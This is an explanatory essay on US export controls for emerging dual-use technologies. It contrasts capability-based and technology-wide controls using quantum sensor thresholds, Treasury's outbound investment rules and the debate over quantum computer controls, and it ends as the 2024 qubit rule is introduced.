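# Export controls on emerging dual-use technologies: restricting military capabilities or whole technologies, from quantum devices to AI chips

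## How export controls work, and two ways to draw them

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments control exports of weapons and of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The same machine tool, for example, can shape a part for a car or a missile. According to the Swedish research institute SIPRI, trade sanctions target a particular state or buyer to make it change its behavior. Export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and are meant to slow the spread of dangerous weapons. Sanctions and export controls have, however, grown harder to tell apart.

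Officials who write export controls on new technologies can restrict only the items and uses that give a military an advantage, or they can withhold the parts, machines and know-how behind every application, including civilian ones. Most real rules fall somewhere between, and they all use the same few legal tools.

### Lists, licenses and customers

In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of military items, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use items. BIS keeps a control list in which each numbered entry describes an item. Its *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains the numbering. In 4A906, the entry for quantum computers, the 4 stands for computers, one of ten categories, and the A stands for equipment. Other letters stand for production and test equipment (B), materials (C),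 software (D) and technology (E), which here means know-how such as designs and instructions. The 906 falls in the range from 900 to 979, which marks controls that a smaller group of states shares outside the full international regimes.

An entry gives the reasons an item is controlled. The exporter then looks up the destination in a chart of countries, where an X against any of those reasons means the shipment needs a license. BIS gives a made-up example of a $10,000 item bound for Chad, under an entry with national security and anti-terrorism controls. Chad has an X for national security but not for anti-terrorism, so the exporter needs a license unless an exception applies. The entry limits the exception for low-value shipments to $5,000, but another exception may cover the sale.

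Some rules apply by country group instead. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A license is the government's permission for a particular export, and each rule has a policy for judging applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting contrary to the national security* (2014) set that standard for all items, even ordinary ones, going to certain Russian organizations.

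The Entity List names companies, research institutions, government bodies and individuals that US officials reasonably believe are acting against American security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. Each listing states which items need a license and how officials will judge applications, and license exceptions almost never apply. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security expanded the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. It suspended the expansion in November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

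An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with an item, even if the item is on no list. Jones (2021), in *Trading Emerging Technologies*, recounts that American officials adopted "catch-all" rules of this kind in the early 1990s because they had decided that lists alone missed too many goods bound for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. Jones adds that regulators and companies found the rules hard to work with and still preferred clear list entries.

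An export can take place without anything crossing a border. If an American company shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer in its Chicago office, the law treats this as an export to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it can require a license just as a shipment can.

Governments coordinate their control lists through four informal regimes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, matters most for new technology. Its members decide by consensus which conventional arms and dual-use items to control, then write those controls into their own law. Russia, a member, has vetoed new entries. China applied to join in the 2000s, but its application stalled. According to SIPRI, Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, though its members' talks on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing contributed to controls that states and the EU later adopted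 on their own. Members still reached some decisions in 2025, which the EU included in its September 2026 list update along with extra commitments by EU member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

### Four settings and two kinds of control

Whatever its legal form, a control has to settle four matters:

- the layer: a finished product, a component, a material, or the know-how to make them;
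- the performance threshold, if there is one, such as 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) or a given processing speed for an AI chip;
- the recipient: a country, an organization or a single person;
- the use, which may be a named weapons program or anything at all.

A capability-based control applies only where an item or transfer gives a specified, militarily useful capability, judged by measured performance or intended use. A technology-wide control covers the inputs, equipment and know-how behind all applications of a technology, whatever the buyer's purpose. These are working labels for the two ends of a range and have no legal standing. Officials and scholars more often call controls "narrow", "targeted" or "broad".

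To see the difference, suppose a company develops a new underwater microphone. Biologists want to use it to count whales, and navies want to use it to find submarines. Its sensitivity comes from a synthetic crystal, which technicians grow in a special furnace by a method that few people know.

| Setting | Capability-based control | Technology-wide control |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The finished microphone | The crystal, the furnace and the growing method |
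| Threshold | Sensitive enough to track a quiet submarine | None, or low enough to take in every useful crystal |
| Recipient | Any buyer in a country of concern; civilian buyers can get a license | Any buyer in a country of concern, with a presumption of denial |
| Use | Naval use, even below the threshold | Any use |

The capability-based control stops the best microphones from reaching a rival's navy, and it stops a cheap one too if the seller knows that a naval shipyard has ordered it. It doesn't stop a trading company from buying a thousand cheap microphones and passing them to the navy to wire into an array. It also doesn't stop a medical-equipment factory from buying a furnace in good faith and switching it to naval work five years later.

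The technology-wide control covers the furnace. It also affects the factory that wanted the crystals for hospital scanners and has never dealt with a navy, and perhaps the foreign doctoral student in the inventor's own laboratory. Neither this control nor the one limited to military capabilities achieves much if a firm in a third country grows the same crystal and will sell it to anyone.

### The 2018 Act and its fourteen categories

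For most of their history, dual-use lists were closer to the capability-based end. Jones explains that list makers started from a weapons system and worked back to the parts and technologies that went into it. This method requires a weapon to start from, but a technology still in the laboratory may have no settled military use. In the 2010s, members of Congress worried that Chinese buyers and investors were acquiring such technologies before anyone had thought to list them.

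Congress responded with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Representatives Ed Royce, a Republican, and Eliot Engel, a Democrat, sponsored the original bill (Ambrose 2018, *US Creating New Export Controls for 'Emerging Technologies'*). President Trump signed a modified version in August 2018 as part of the annual defense act, which also widened government review of foreign investment to keep rivals from buying companies whose products they could not import.

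Section 1758 of the Act orders the President to run a permanent process, across several departments, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already on the older lists. According to the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the officials who run it must weigh three factors:

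- how far the technology has developed in foreign countries;
- what export controls may do to its development in the United States;
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

All three concern whether a control would work and what its drawbacks would be. The size of the military advantage is covered only by the phrase "essential to the national security". Congress did not define "national security" or "emerging and foundational". In ordinary use, an emerging technology is still taking shape, and a foundational technology is one that many others depend on.

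Once officials have identified a technology, the Commerce Department must at least require a license to export it to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. This requirement covers China. The department has wide discretion to go beyond this minimum, though it must consider the technology's likely users and uses. The State Department must also propose the technology to the relevant international export control regime. If the regime has not listed it after three years, the agency in charge may decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control.

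Officials who want to control a single sensor and those who want to control a whole industry's tools can both find support in the Act's statement of policy. Under the U.S. Code, the government may use export controls "only to the extent necessary", after full consideration of the effect on the economy, and should tailor them to core technologies that could pose a serious threat. But the controls are also meant to preserve America's "qualitative military superiority" and protect its lead in science and manufacturing, "including foundational technology that is essential to innovation".

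In November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public to help it identify emerging technologies to control. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 categories: biotechnology, artificial intelligence, navigation and timing, microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics, quantum information and sensing, logistics, 3D printing, robotics, brain-computer interfaces, hypersonics, advanced materials and surveillance. The examples under artificial intelligence alone ranged from speech recognition and game playing to AI chips. BIS was looking for specific technologies within these categories and did not propose to control everything in them. It asked how to define "emerging", how mature a technology should be before controls begin, and how controls would affect American leadership. It excluded fundamental research, meaning research whose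 results scientists ordinarily publish.

BIS received more than 200 responses, which Jones describes as mostly negative. Many said BIS should have begun with particular technologies and shown why each was a threat. Samuel Evans, a research fellow at Harvard, pointed out that BIS had said in the notice itself that nobody had yet evaluated these technologies for their effect on national security. Officials cannot write a performance threshold for a technology if they do not know what it will do for an army. They can only wait, or control the technology at an earlier layer, before its uses are known.

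### The case for narrow controls

The responses, summarized in Schwarber's *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for 'Emerging Technologies'* (2019), contain much of the case for waiting, or at least for keeping controls narrow. IBM favored a "narrow list" aimed at specific, non-commercial applications, and warned that many of the categories included old technologies sold worldwide. The National Venture Capital Association worried that small companies that recruit abroad would need licenses for their own staff. These groups had money at stake, and in 2019 they were predicting losses because there were none yet to measure, but their argument does not depend on their motives. When a license is refused, the seller always loses a sale, while the buyer goes without only if nobody else sells the item. Congress accepted this point in the 2018 Act, which describes one-country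 controls on widely available goods as generally less effective.

Coordination with allies therefore matters a great deal. It keeps buyers from turning to other suppliers and American firms from losing business to foreign ones, as Congress has stressed and the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* sets out. Allies agree more easily when an item has an obvious military use. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar members to control "intrusion software", the tools for breaking into computers. American companies protested so strongly that Washington withdrew its own version of the rule, and in 2017 negotiators settled on a narrower text with broad exemptions. Jones attributes much of the dispute to the software's largely non-military use.

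Universities and scientific societies had different concerns. Several optics and physics groups, including the American Physical Society, argued in a joint comment that most quantum technologies were too immature to control and that existing rules already covered quantum sensors adequately. They asked BIS not to control the ordinary equipment that quantum laboratories depend on, since much of it came from abroad and American firms needed to keep that trade open. They were most concerned about deemed exports. Few people can do this work, and many of those in American laboratories are foreign, some of them Chinese. A license requirement could drive them away from the United States, which hoped to stay ahead in the field.

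History also gives narrow controls some support. In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) reviewed controls during and after the Cold War and found that the controls slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and spurred them to develop their own technology. Most of that record concerns nuclear, chemical and missile programs, where a delay of a few years may matter a lot. For a commercial technology, the same delay could matter more or less, depending on how fast the leader advances in the meantime.

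### The case for broad controls

The argument for broad controls is that a government can check whether a product exceeds a technical threshold before it ships, but not how the buyer will use it. Once a general-purpose machine is abroad, the exporting government knows little about who runs it, and an honest civilian buyer may take a defense contract the following year. When a product serves both civilian and military markets, a control based on the buyer's purpose therefore depends largely on the buyer's word.

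China's policy of military-civil fusion makes this worse. The government pushes companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, people and facilities, so that civilian progress also serves the military. Jones credits the policy with much of the momentum behind the 2018 Act. If a state can use a civilian laboratory's work whenever it likes, a licensing officer can learn very little from the laboratory's own intentions, even if they are sincere. CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), a paper from a Washington research center, counts military-civil fusion among the problems that the Wassenaar Arrangement is too narrow to handle.

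How widely this argument applies is open to dispute. The policy shows that technology can pass from civilian laboratories to the army, but not how much any given laboratory passes on or whether a particular item would make a difference to the army. A small chance of diversion may be enough reason to refuse to export a machine that can design warheads. But refusing every Chinese buyer of a cheap component that many countries make gives up a lot of trade and may not deprive the army of anything.

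Broad controls also address the problem that the 2018 consultation exposed. Engineers developed graphics processors for video games years before researchers found that the same chips were good for training AI systems. A list maker working back from weapons would have had no reason to notice them. Controlling a foundational input restricts even the military uses that nobody has foreseen. Jones draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that export control is the wrong tool if we can only speculate about how a technology will affect national security. The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to burden an industry for nothing by imposing controls too early or to impose them after the equipment has been shipped.

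Even if all this is right, governments still need an input they can withhold. Gallagher and colleagues think this is possible where hardware depends on a few sources of materials or components, but likely to fail where a technology is almost entirely software. They charted five technologies by whether denial was feasible and desirable. They judged computer vision desirable to control but too widespread. Quantum computing, quantum sensing and advanced navigation could be controlled for a time, but the danger was not clear enough to outweigh the benefits of private development. Only hypersonic technology met both criteria, and only for the goal of keeping it from spreading to more countries. The placements are subjective, as they acknowledged, and reflect the state of the technologies in 2023.

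### From a relative advantage to the largest possible lead

On September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, said the United States would no longer settle for a "relative" advantage over competitors in certain key technologies (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). For years, it had followed a "sliding scale" approach, which required staying a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said that because some technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, are foundational, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

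Suppose American firms make the tenth generation of a chip and Chinese factories can make only the sixth. Under the sliding scale, Washington can let firms sell the eighth generation to China and release the ninth when the eleventh arrives, so the threshold stays two generations behind the newest chips. A capability-based control works well here because officials need to know only what the newest chips can do.

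If the aim is the largest possible lead, selling the eighth generation is a mistake, because it gives Chinese buyers chips two generations better than they could make at home. The threshold should stay fixed as the frontier advances. The main concern also shifts from finished chips to the tools, components and know-how needed to make them. A machine that would take a Chinese factory from the sixth generation to the seventh shortens the lead even if the factory only makes chips for washing machines, so the buyer's purpose no longer matters much. Anyone who accepts Sullivan's aim therefore has a strong reason to prefer technology-wide control.

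This reason is strong but not conclusive, because foreign sales help pay for the research that keeps the leader ahead, and a customer who can no longer buy the technology has a strong incentive to build it. A broad control widens the lead only if it slows the rival more than it slows the leader, even after counting the rival's added effort to develop its own technology. The 2018 Act reflects part of this problem by linking American leadership to firms' ability to compete in world markets.

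Sullivan's speech gave export controls another purpose. Citing the measures against Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, he called export controls a potential "strategic asset" that could impose costs on adversaries and over time degrade their forces. This use resembles sanctions and fits poorly with regimes designed to stop the spread of weapons. A comment on US-EU cooperation, published by the law firm Akin Gump (2022) eight months before the speech, had warned that controls for such non-traditional purposes would need significant changes in law and policy, particularly in EU member states. Allies also had to decide whether they shared the aim. CNAS notes that Sullivan and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen insisted the main motive was security, not economic competition. But in 2021 Jones had judged that recent American policy seemed aimed at monopolizing certain technologies for economic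 advantage.

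## Quantum sensors: controls set by measured performance

The US control list covers the most sensitive instruments for measuring magnetic fields and gravity, and it identifies them mainly by how well they measure. If the performance on an instrument's data sheet is better than the figure on the list, exporting it to many destinations requires a license, whoever the buyer is. This is one of the closest existing rules to a purely capability-based control.

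Many of these instruments are quantum sensors, which measure time, motion, gravity or magnetism using the behavior of atoms or of electric currents in a superconductor. Atoms of one kind are identical everywhere, so they make excellent reference standards.

### How the sensors work

A cesium atomic clock tunes an electronic oscillator to the frequency that cesium atoms absorb, 9,192,631,770 cycles per second, and counts the oscillator's cycles.

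An atomic magnetometer contains a vapor cell, a small glass container of rubidium or cesium gas. The atoms are magnetic. A laser lines them up, and they then wobble around the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, as a spinning top wobbles around the vertical. They wobble faster in a stronger field. For rubidium-87, the rate is about 7 times a second for each nanotesla, or about 350,000 times a second in the Earth's field of roughly 50,000 nanotesla. A steel object that changes the field by 0.02 nanotesla shifts that rate by only 0.14 cycles per second, which a good instrument can detect. Another design, the SQUID (superconducting quantum interference device), senses the field with a superconducting loop and works only at very low temperatures.

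An atomic gravimeter drops a cloud of very cold atoms through a vacuum and hits them with three laser pulses, a time *T* apart. The pulses split each atom's wave into two paths and bring them back together. Gravity (*g*) shifts the resulting interference pattern by an amount

φ = *k g T*²,

where *k* depends on the wavelength of the laser. Doubling *T* makes the instrument four times as sensitive, but the atoms then fall four times as far and need a taller chamber. This is one reason the instruments are hard to shrink.

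The same apparatus works as an accelerometer when turned on its side. A navigation computer adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get distance, as FAS explains in a handbook on missile technology. Errors add up in the same way, so if an accelerometer always reads 0.001 meters per second squared too high, a missile's estimated position will be off by about 180 meters after ten minutes.

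### Military and civilian uses

The most immediate military use is navigation without GPS. Satellite signals are weak, and adversaries increasingly jam them or broadcast false ones, according to CNAS's *Atomic Advantage* (2025). A Lawrence Livermore report, *How Quantum Sensing Will Help Solve GPS Denial in Warfare*, describes such interference as a key part of modern combat, citing the war in Ukraine. With a good clock and good accelerometers, a submarine or drone can work out its position from its last known location. It can also carry a magnetometer or gravimeter and compare the readings with a stored map of the Earth's magnetic or gravitational field. Neither method emits a signal that would reveal the vehicle or relies on an outside signal that an enemy could jam.

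Aircraft can use the same instruments to look for submarines, whose steel hulls distort the Earth's magnetic field. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, from CSIS, another Washington research center, argues that quantum sensors could nullify weapons that depend on stealth, including submarines. But the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting a submarine from ten times as far away takes an instrument a thousand times as sensitive, and natural changes in the Earth's field begin to mask the signal long before that point. *Quantum Sensing and National Security*, from the industry consortium QED-C, supports faster deployment but warns against spending heavily on concepts whose advantage is likely to stay marginal.

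Detecting tunnels is a less ambitious goal. A tunnel two meters wide, centered ten meters down in ordinary soil, lowers gravity directly above it by about 8 microgals, or less than a hundred-millionth of its normal strength. The best ground gravimeters can measure this.

Civilian users want much the same performance. Doctors can use magnetometers to record the magnetic fields of the heart and brain, and surveyors use them to look for minerals. Surveyors also use gravimeters to look for underground cavities, and a construction company checking for sinkholes needs about the same gravimeter as an army looking for tunnels. Telecommunications networks, power grids and financial exchanges need precise timing, most of which now comes from the atomic clocks aboard GPS satellites.

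Most quantum sensors other than clocks are only beginning to leave the laboratory. CNAS's *Accelerate America's Quantum Technology Leadership* (2025) reports demonstrations in aircraft, at sea and in space, including tests of magnetic navigation at Joint Base Charleston and of optical clocks on ships. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial firms, announced field tests in five areas. CNAS expects quantum sensors to provide reliable navigation within a few years if development continues, but says many prototypes are still too bulky and fragile for wide use.

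### The entries for magnetometers and gravimeters

The two main entries are 6A006 for magnetometers and 6A007 for gravimeters. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's continuously updated online text, gives these thresholds as of August 2026:

| Instrument | Covered if it is |
|---|---|
| Atomic magnetometer (the "optically pumped" type) | better than 20 pT |
| SQUID built to work in motion | better than 20 pT |
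| SQUID built for stationary use | 0.05 pT or better |
| Fluxgate magnetometer, a common non-quantum type | 10 pT or better |
| Ground gravimeter | better than 10 microgals |
| Gravimeter for moving platforms | better than 700 microgals, both at rest and in service, and able to settle in under two minutes |
| Gravity gradiometer, which measures how gravity changes from place to place | any performance |

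A picotesla (pT) is a thousandth of a nanotesla. For magnetometers, "sensitivity" means the instrument's own noise, which sets the smallest signal it can measure, so a lower number is better. The thresholds in the table apply at 1 hertz (one cycle per second). Their full unit is picotesla per square root hertz, because an instrument picks up more noise when it measures a wider band of frequencies. A magnetometer rated at 20 has about 20 pT of noise in a band one hertz wide and 40 pT in a band four hertz wide.

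The controls are much looser for stationary instruments. A SQUID on a laboratory bench has to be 400 times as sensitive as one built to work in motion before 6A006 covers it, and a ground gravimeter has to be 70 times as accurate as a mobile one to be controlled. The list contains no explanation of its figures, but the pattern fits military needs. Hunting or guiding a submarine requires an instrument on a moving platform, where vibration and the vehicle's own magnetism swamp small signals. A fairly good reading under those conditions is harder to get than an excellent one in a laboratory, and more useful to a navy. The 10-microgal threshold for ground gravimeters also makes sense, since it is close to the signal from the tunnel described above.

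The fit is imperfect. The 20 pT threshold for atomic magnetometers makes no allowance for stationary use, so it applies equally to one in an observatory and one on a patrol aircraft. Gravity gradiometers are controlled whatever their performance. Ground gravimeters with a quartz element, an old design, are exempt regardless of accuracy. 6A006 excludes instruments "specially designed" for fishing or for measuring the body's magnetic fields in medical diagnosis. These exclusions depend on the purpose for which the maker designed the instrument, not on the buyer's intended use, while the rest of the entry depends on performance.

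Base's *ECCN 6A107*, a page on a public-data site, shows a missile-technology entry for airborne and marine gravimeters that 6A007 does not cover. Magnetometers that fall short of 6A006 but are better than 1 nanotesla belong to a lower-tier entry, 6A996, which Base lists under anti-terrorism and regional stability controls but not national security controls. Base also describes an entry for equipment that makes and calibrates ground gravimeters better than 0.1 milligal, or 100 microgals. A firm may therefore need a license to export the production equipment for a gravimeter that 6A007 would not cover, so the list controls some foundational inputs as well as finished sensors.

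### Two magnetometers and one entry

Suppose a company makes two atomic magnetometers. Model H, for hospitals, has a sensitivity of 0.01 pT and can detect the brain's faint magnetic field. Model A, for aircraft, has a sensitivity of 5 pT. Both are better than 20 pT, the hospital model by a factor of 2,000.

If the company designed model H specially for medical diagnosis, 6A006 does not cover it, although it is 500 times as sensitive as the aircraft model. But magnetometers this sensitive usually work only inside a shielded room that blocks the Earth's field, so model H would be useless on a plane.

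Suppose that doctors at the hospital want to record heartbeats without a shielded room and order model A. The exclusion no longer applies, because the company did not design model A for medicine. The hospital and the air force are now buying the same product under the same entry, and if both are in China, both sales need a license. Their different purposes matter only when officials judge the applications. Officials may approve the hospital's and refuse the air force's.

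The performance test can also miss a military sale. If model A had a sensitivity of 30 pT, 6A006 would not cover it even if the buyer were a navy. The exporter would still have to check the lower-tier entry and any end-use controls.

Licensing delays exports even when officials approve them. Geometrics sells and rents the MagArrow, a cesium-vapor magnetometer that surveyors fly beneath drones, and classifies it under 6A006. Its *MagArrow Export License FAQ* tells customers that a license takes about six weeks for either a purchase or a rental. Exports to most countries require a license, though exports to some, including Australia and Argentina, do not.

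### Treasury's test of purpose

The Treasury Department (2024) regulated quantum sensors by their intended use, with no sensitivity threshold, when it restricted American investment in Chinese technology companies. Unlike export controls, which apply to sales, the rule applies to investment, because investors often bring advice and contacts along with their money. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the final rule bars Americans from investing in a company that develops or makes a quantum sensing platform that the company designed or intends for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use.

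The same rule bars Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops a quantum computer or makes its critical components, regardless of the computer's intended use. One commenter asked Treasury to exempt medical and geological applications. Treasury refused, reasoning that even small advances could bring China closer to a machine that breaks encryption. Sensors differ because improving a heart monitor does not necessarily help anyone build a better submarine detector.

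A purpose test also suits young companies. A startup with an unfinished prototype may have no performance to measure, but its business plan may already mention naval uses. Treasury explained that its investment thresholds do not always match export thresholds because investment can help a rival with technologies that are less advanced than the controlled exports or earlier in the supply chain.

The drawback is that investors have to find out what the company intends. Americans break the rule if they know the relevant facts, are aware that those facts are highly probable, or have reason to know them, and Treasury expects a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" before they invest. One commenter on the rule's AI provisions complained that companies would have to make subjective judgments about intended use. Investors in sensors face the same difficulty, and China's policy of military-civil fusion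 makes it worse. By contrast, a laboratory can measure a magnetometer's noise in an afternoon without relying on anyone's honesty.

The two tests give different answers in several ordinary cases:

| Atomic magnetometer | An American firm exports it to China | An American fund invests in a Chinese firm that makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pT, for hunting submarines | Needs a license under 6A006 | Prohibited |
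| 5 pT, for mineral surveys | Needs a license under 6A006 | The sensor provision does not apply |
| 0.01 pT, specially designed for medical diagnosis | 6A006 does not apply | The sensor provision does not apply |
| 30 pT, for naval patrols | 6A006 does not apply, but other controls may | Prohibited |

The performance test burdens mineral surveyors because it restricts highly sensitive magnetometers even when their use is civilian. A less sensitive magnetometer intended for naval use can fall outside 6A006, but the purpose test still covers an investment in it if the investor knows or should know about that use.

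Treasury may be losing confidence in purpose tests, at least for AI. Congress wrote the investment program into law in December 2025. The law did not immediately change the 2024 rule but called for several substantive changes, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program*. Treasury proposed a replacement on October 22, 2026. The 2024 rule bans investment in AI developers based on military or surveillance use or the computing power used in training. The proposal would bar investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has otherwise taken a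 relaxed approach to technology controls. The public can comment until December 7, 2026, and the 2024 test for quantum sensors remains in force until Treasury issues a final rule.

### Better devices, uncontrolled parts and small firms

Civilian magnetometers are already more sensitive than the 20 pT threshold. QuSpin's *Scalar Total-Field Atomic Magnetometer* describes a rubidium sensor with a 12-gram head and a typical sensitivity of 3 pT. Another QuSpin model, sold for magnetic observatories and small mobile platforms, has a sensitivity better than 1 pT. As ordinary products improve, a fixed threshold covers more civilian trade each year without any decision to widen the control. A capability-based control on atomic magnetometers could eventually cover nearly all of them.

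The usual answer is to revise the list. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011) shows that BIS amended 6A006 and 52 other entries after Wassenaar members met in December 2010. BIS's 2023 update, which followed the members' 2022 decisions, made only editorial changes to 6A006 and 6A007.

Whether officials should raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If it marks the performance a navy needs to find a submarine, better civilian devices are no reason to change it, because submarines have not become easier to find. If it marks the performance a rival cannot get elsewhere, officials should raise it whenever foreign suppliers catch up. CNAS reports that Chinese research on quantum sensing is growing quickly in volume and influence, and that strong manufacturing supports it. Once Chinese firms can make a good 5 pT magnetometer, blocking American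 exports of similar devices to China costs American firms revenue and does little to slow the Chinese navy.

The controls do not cover all the parts inside the sensors. 6A006 covers "specially designed" components, which may include a vapor cell made for a controlled magnetometer. But 6A007 has no such wording, and many of the lasers in both kinds of instrument are general-purpose products. The list's laser entry, 6A005, bases its limits largely on power. It covers some semiconductor lasers only above 2 watts, while an atomic magnetometer typically needs a few thousandths of a watt of very stable light. A Chinese laboratory could therefore buy the laser freely and build the sensor itself.

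A technology-wide control would cover these lasers, but it would also affect many buyers who have nothing to do with sensors. It would be hard to design, too. According to CNAS (2026), a component central to one type of quantum hardware may be unnecessary for another, and the supply chains will keep changing as the technology matures. RUSI, a British defense research institute, found that existing quantum controls disrupted Chinese hardware development but also sped up the growth of Chinese suppliers. American analysts worry more about their own country's supply. In *Atomic Advantage*, CNAS says that few suppliers make low-noise lasers and vapor cells, and urges the Pentagon to find more. QED-C likewise wants the Pentagon to watch for components that only one company makes. A control that cut these suppliers off from their foreign customers could make the shortage worse.

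The firms that build the sensors are also vulnerable. CNAS counts roughly 20 American companies, from startups to large defense contractors. American institutions produce 44 percent of the world's most cited publications on quantum sensing, the largest share of any country. But sensing receives only about 9 percent of private investment in quantum technology, while computing receives about 80 percent. Orders from government and industry are irregular, so a foreign survey company may be an important customer for a small firm. The firm may lose that customer to a competitor if an export license takes six weeks.

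Analysts mostly respond to this point by recommending domestic funding and purchases rather than looser controls. CNAS wants the Pentagon to set firm timetables for adopting the sensors, and the government to help civilian industries try them. In *Don’t let tariffs ruin America’s Quantum leadership*, CNAS researcher Vidal Bustamante recommends low-interest loans, government contracts and targeted tariff relief. Defense orders could keep a company in business, but they would tie it more closely to military needs and do less to lower the price of a hospital scanner.

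In January 2025, CNAS asked the government to fix gaps in the export controls on quantum computing, press allies to adopt similar rules and tighten the requirements for deemed exports, but it asked for no new controls on sensors. Its *Atomic Advantage*, published four months later, mainly recommended equipping the military, strengthening supply chains, expanding civilian use and funding research. Neither the physics and optics groups in the 2018 consultation nor Gallagher and colleagues in 2023 had favored broader sensor controls.

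## Quantum computers: controls on the machine and its supply chain

On September 6, 2024, the United States began requiring licenses to export advanced quantum computers and many of the refrigerators, chips and purified materials used to build them. Navies can already use the magnetometers covered by the older sensor entries, but no quantum computer was yet useful to them. Some analysts had advised the government to wait until the technology was more mature.

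### Qubits, gates and errors

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a combination of the two. A group of *n* qubits can be in a combination of every possible string of *n* zeros and ones, so a full description of the group takes 2ⁿ numbers, one for each string. A quantum computer changes these numbers with gates, which act on one or two qubits at a time. The C-NOT ("controlled-NOT") gate, for instance, flips one qubit if another is 1. Measuring the qubits at the end produces only one string, so a quantum program has to make the wrong answers cancel out first.

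Mathematicians know of only a few problems for which quantum computers help a lot. One is finding the prime factors of a very large number. RSA encryption, which helps protect internet traffic, relies on ordinary computers being unable to do this in any reasonable time. The common RSA-2048 version uses a 617-digit number. A large enough quantum computer could factor that number and decrypt the messages, including old ones that an intelligence service had recorded. Quantum computers may also help chemists design drugs and materials.

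Engineers build qubits from superconducting circuits, single atoms, electrons in silicon or particles of light, and have not settled on one type. All of these qubits are prone to errors. On the best machines, a two-qubit gate fails roughly once in a thousand uses, but factoring an RSA-2048 number takes billions of gates. Error correction addresses this by spreading the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical qubits, so that the machine can find and undo mistakes.

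### The debate before 2024

In 2022 RAND, an American research institute, advised against export controls on quantum computers but supported them for advanced sensors. In *To Restrict, or Not to Restrict, That Is the Quantum Question*, Howell (2023) saw reason to treat the two differently because sensors had fairly clear military uses, some of which China might achieve within five years, while nobody could predict which quantum computers would matter to a military or what they would be made of.

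Howell, a researcher at CNAS, thought quantum technology was "ripe for restriction" in principle. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of BIS, had hinted in October 2022 that new controls were coming: "If I were a betting person, I'd put down money on that." But Howell found a problem with each way of writing them:

- Officials could name more Chinese buyers, but this takes a lot of work and misses subsidiaries. Companies in Germany, the Netherlands, Japan or Singapore could also take over the orders.
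- Officials could restrict particular uses, such as modeling nuclear materials, but they would need very good intelligence to tell military work from peaceful work.
- They could control whole computers, but few were worth controlling and engineers had not agreed on how to measure them. China claimed a 24-qubit machine at a time when Howell thought useful work might take a million qubits.
- They could control components, but developers were pursuing at least 12 designs with very little overlap in parts. Superconducting qubits need special refrigerators, for example, while trapped ions need high-quality lasers. Blocking refrigerators could cripple China's program or make no difference to it, depending on which design won.

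Howell also worried that export controls could hurt American quantum companies and research. Many startups had no clear revenue, much of the best talent was abroad, and American and Chinese scientists were each other's most frequent partners in quantum research. Cutting those ties could slow American work and leave the US government knowing less about China's. Howell preferred to track American investment in Chinese quantum companies, map the supply chain, and reconsider export controls later, perhaps once the United States had a definite lead.

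CSIS also favored narrow controls. In a 2023 paper it noted that China already had an advantage, especially in research spending, as Jennings reported in the *South China Morning Post*. A rival that can pay for its own research needs imported technology less, which weakens the case for a broad ban. CSIS suspected that a broad ban was coming anyway. The Commerce Department had just barred companies that took federal chip subsidies from helping "countries of concern" with quantum technology, and CSIS saw this minor rule as a possible first step toward controls like those on semiconductors.

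The case for acting early starts from the same uncertainty. A refrigerator that a Chinese laboratory buys this year will still be cooling chips in ten years. Few companies make the largest refrigerators, but that can change as the market grows. If a government waits for proof of military value, its controls may come too late to have any effect.

Encryption provides a more specific reason for controls. Governments and companies are replacing RSA with methods that quantum computers are not known to break, and this will take years. If controls delay a Chinese code-breaking machine until most of them have switched, the machine will be worth much less, so even a delay of a few years could matter a great deal. But this only helps if the controls do delay China, and Howell doubted that anyone could know which parts to block.

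### The 34-qubit threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its rule as *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). It was an "interim final rule", meaning it took effect at once and the public could comment afterward. It also covered some chipmaking tools and 3D printers.

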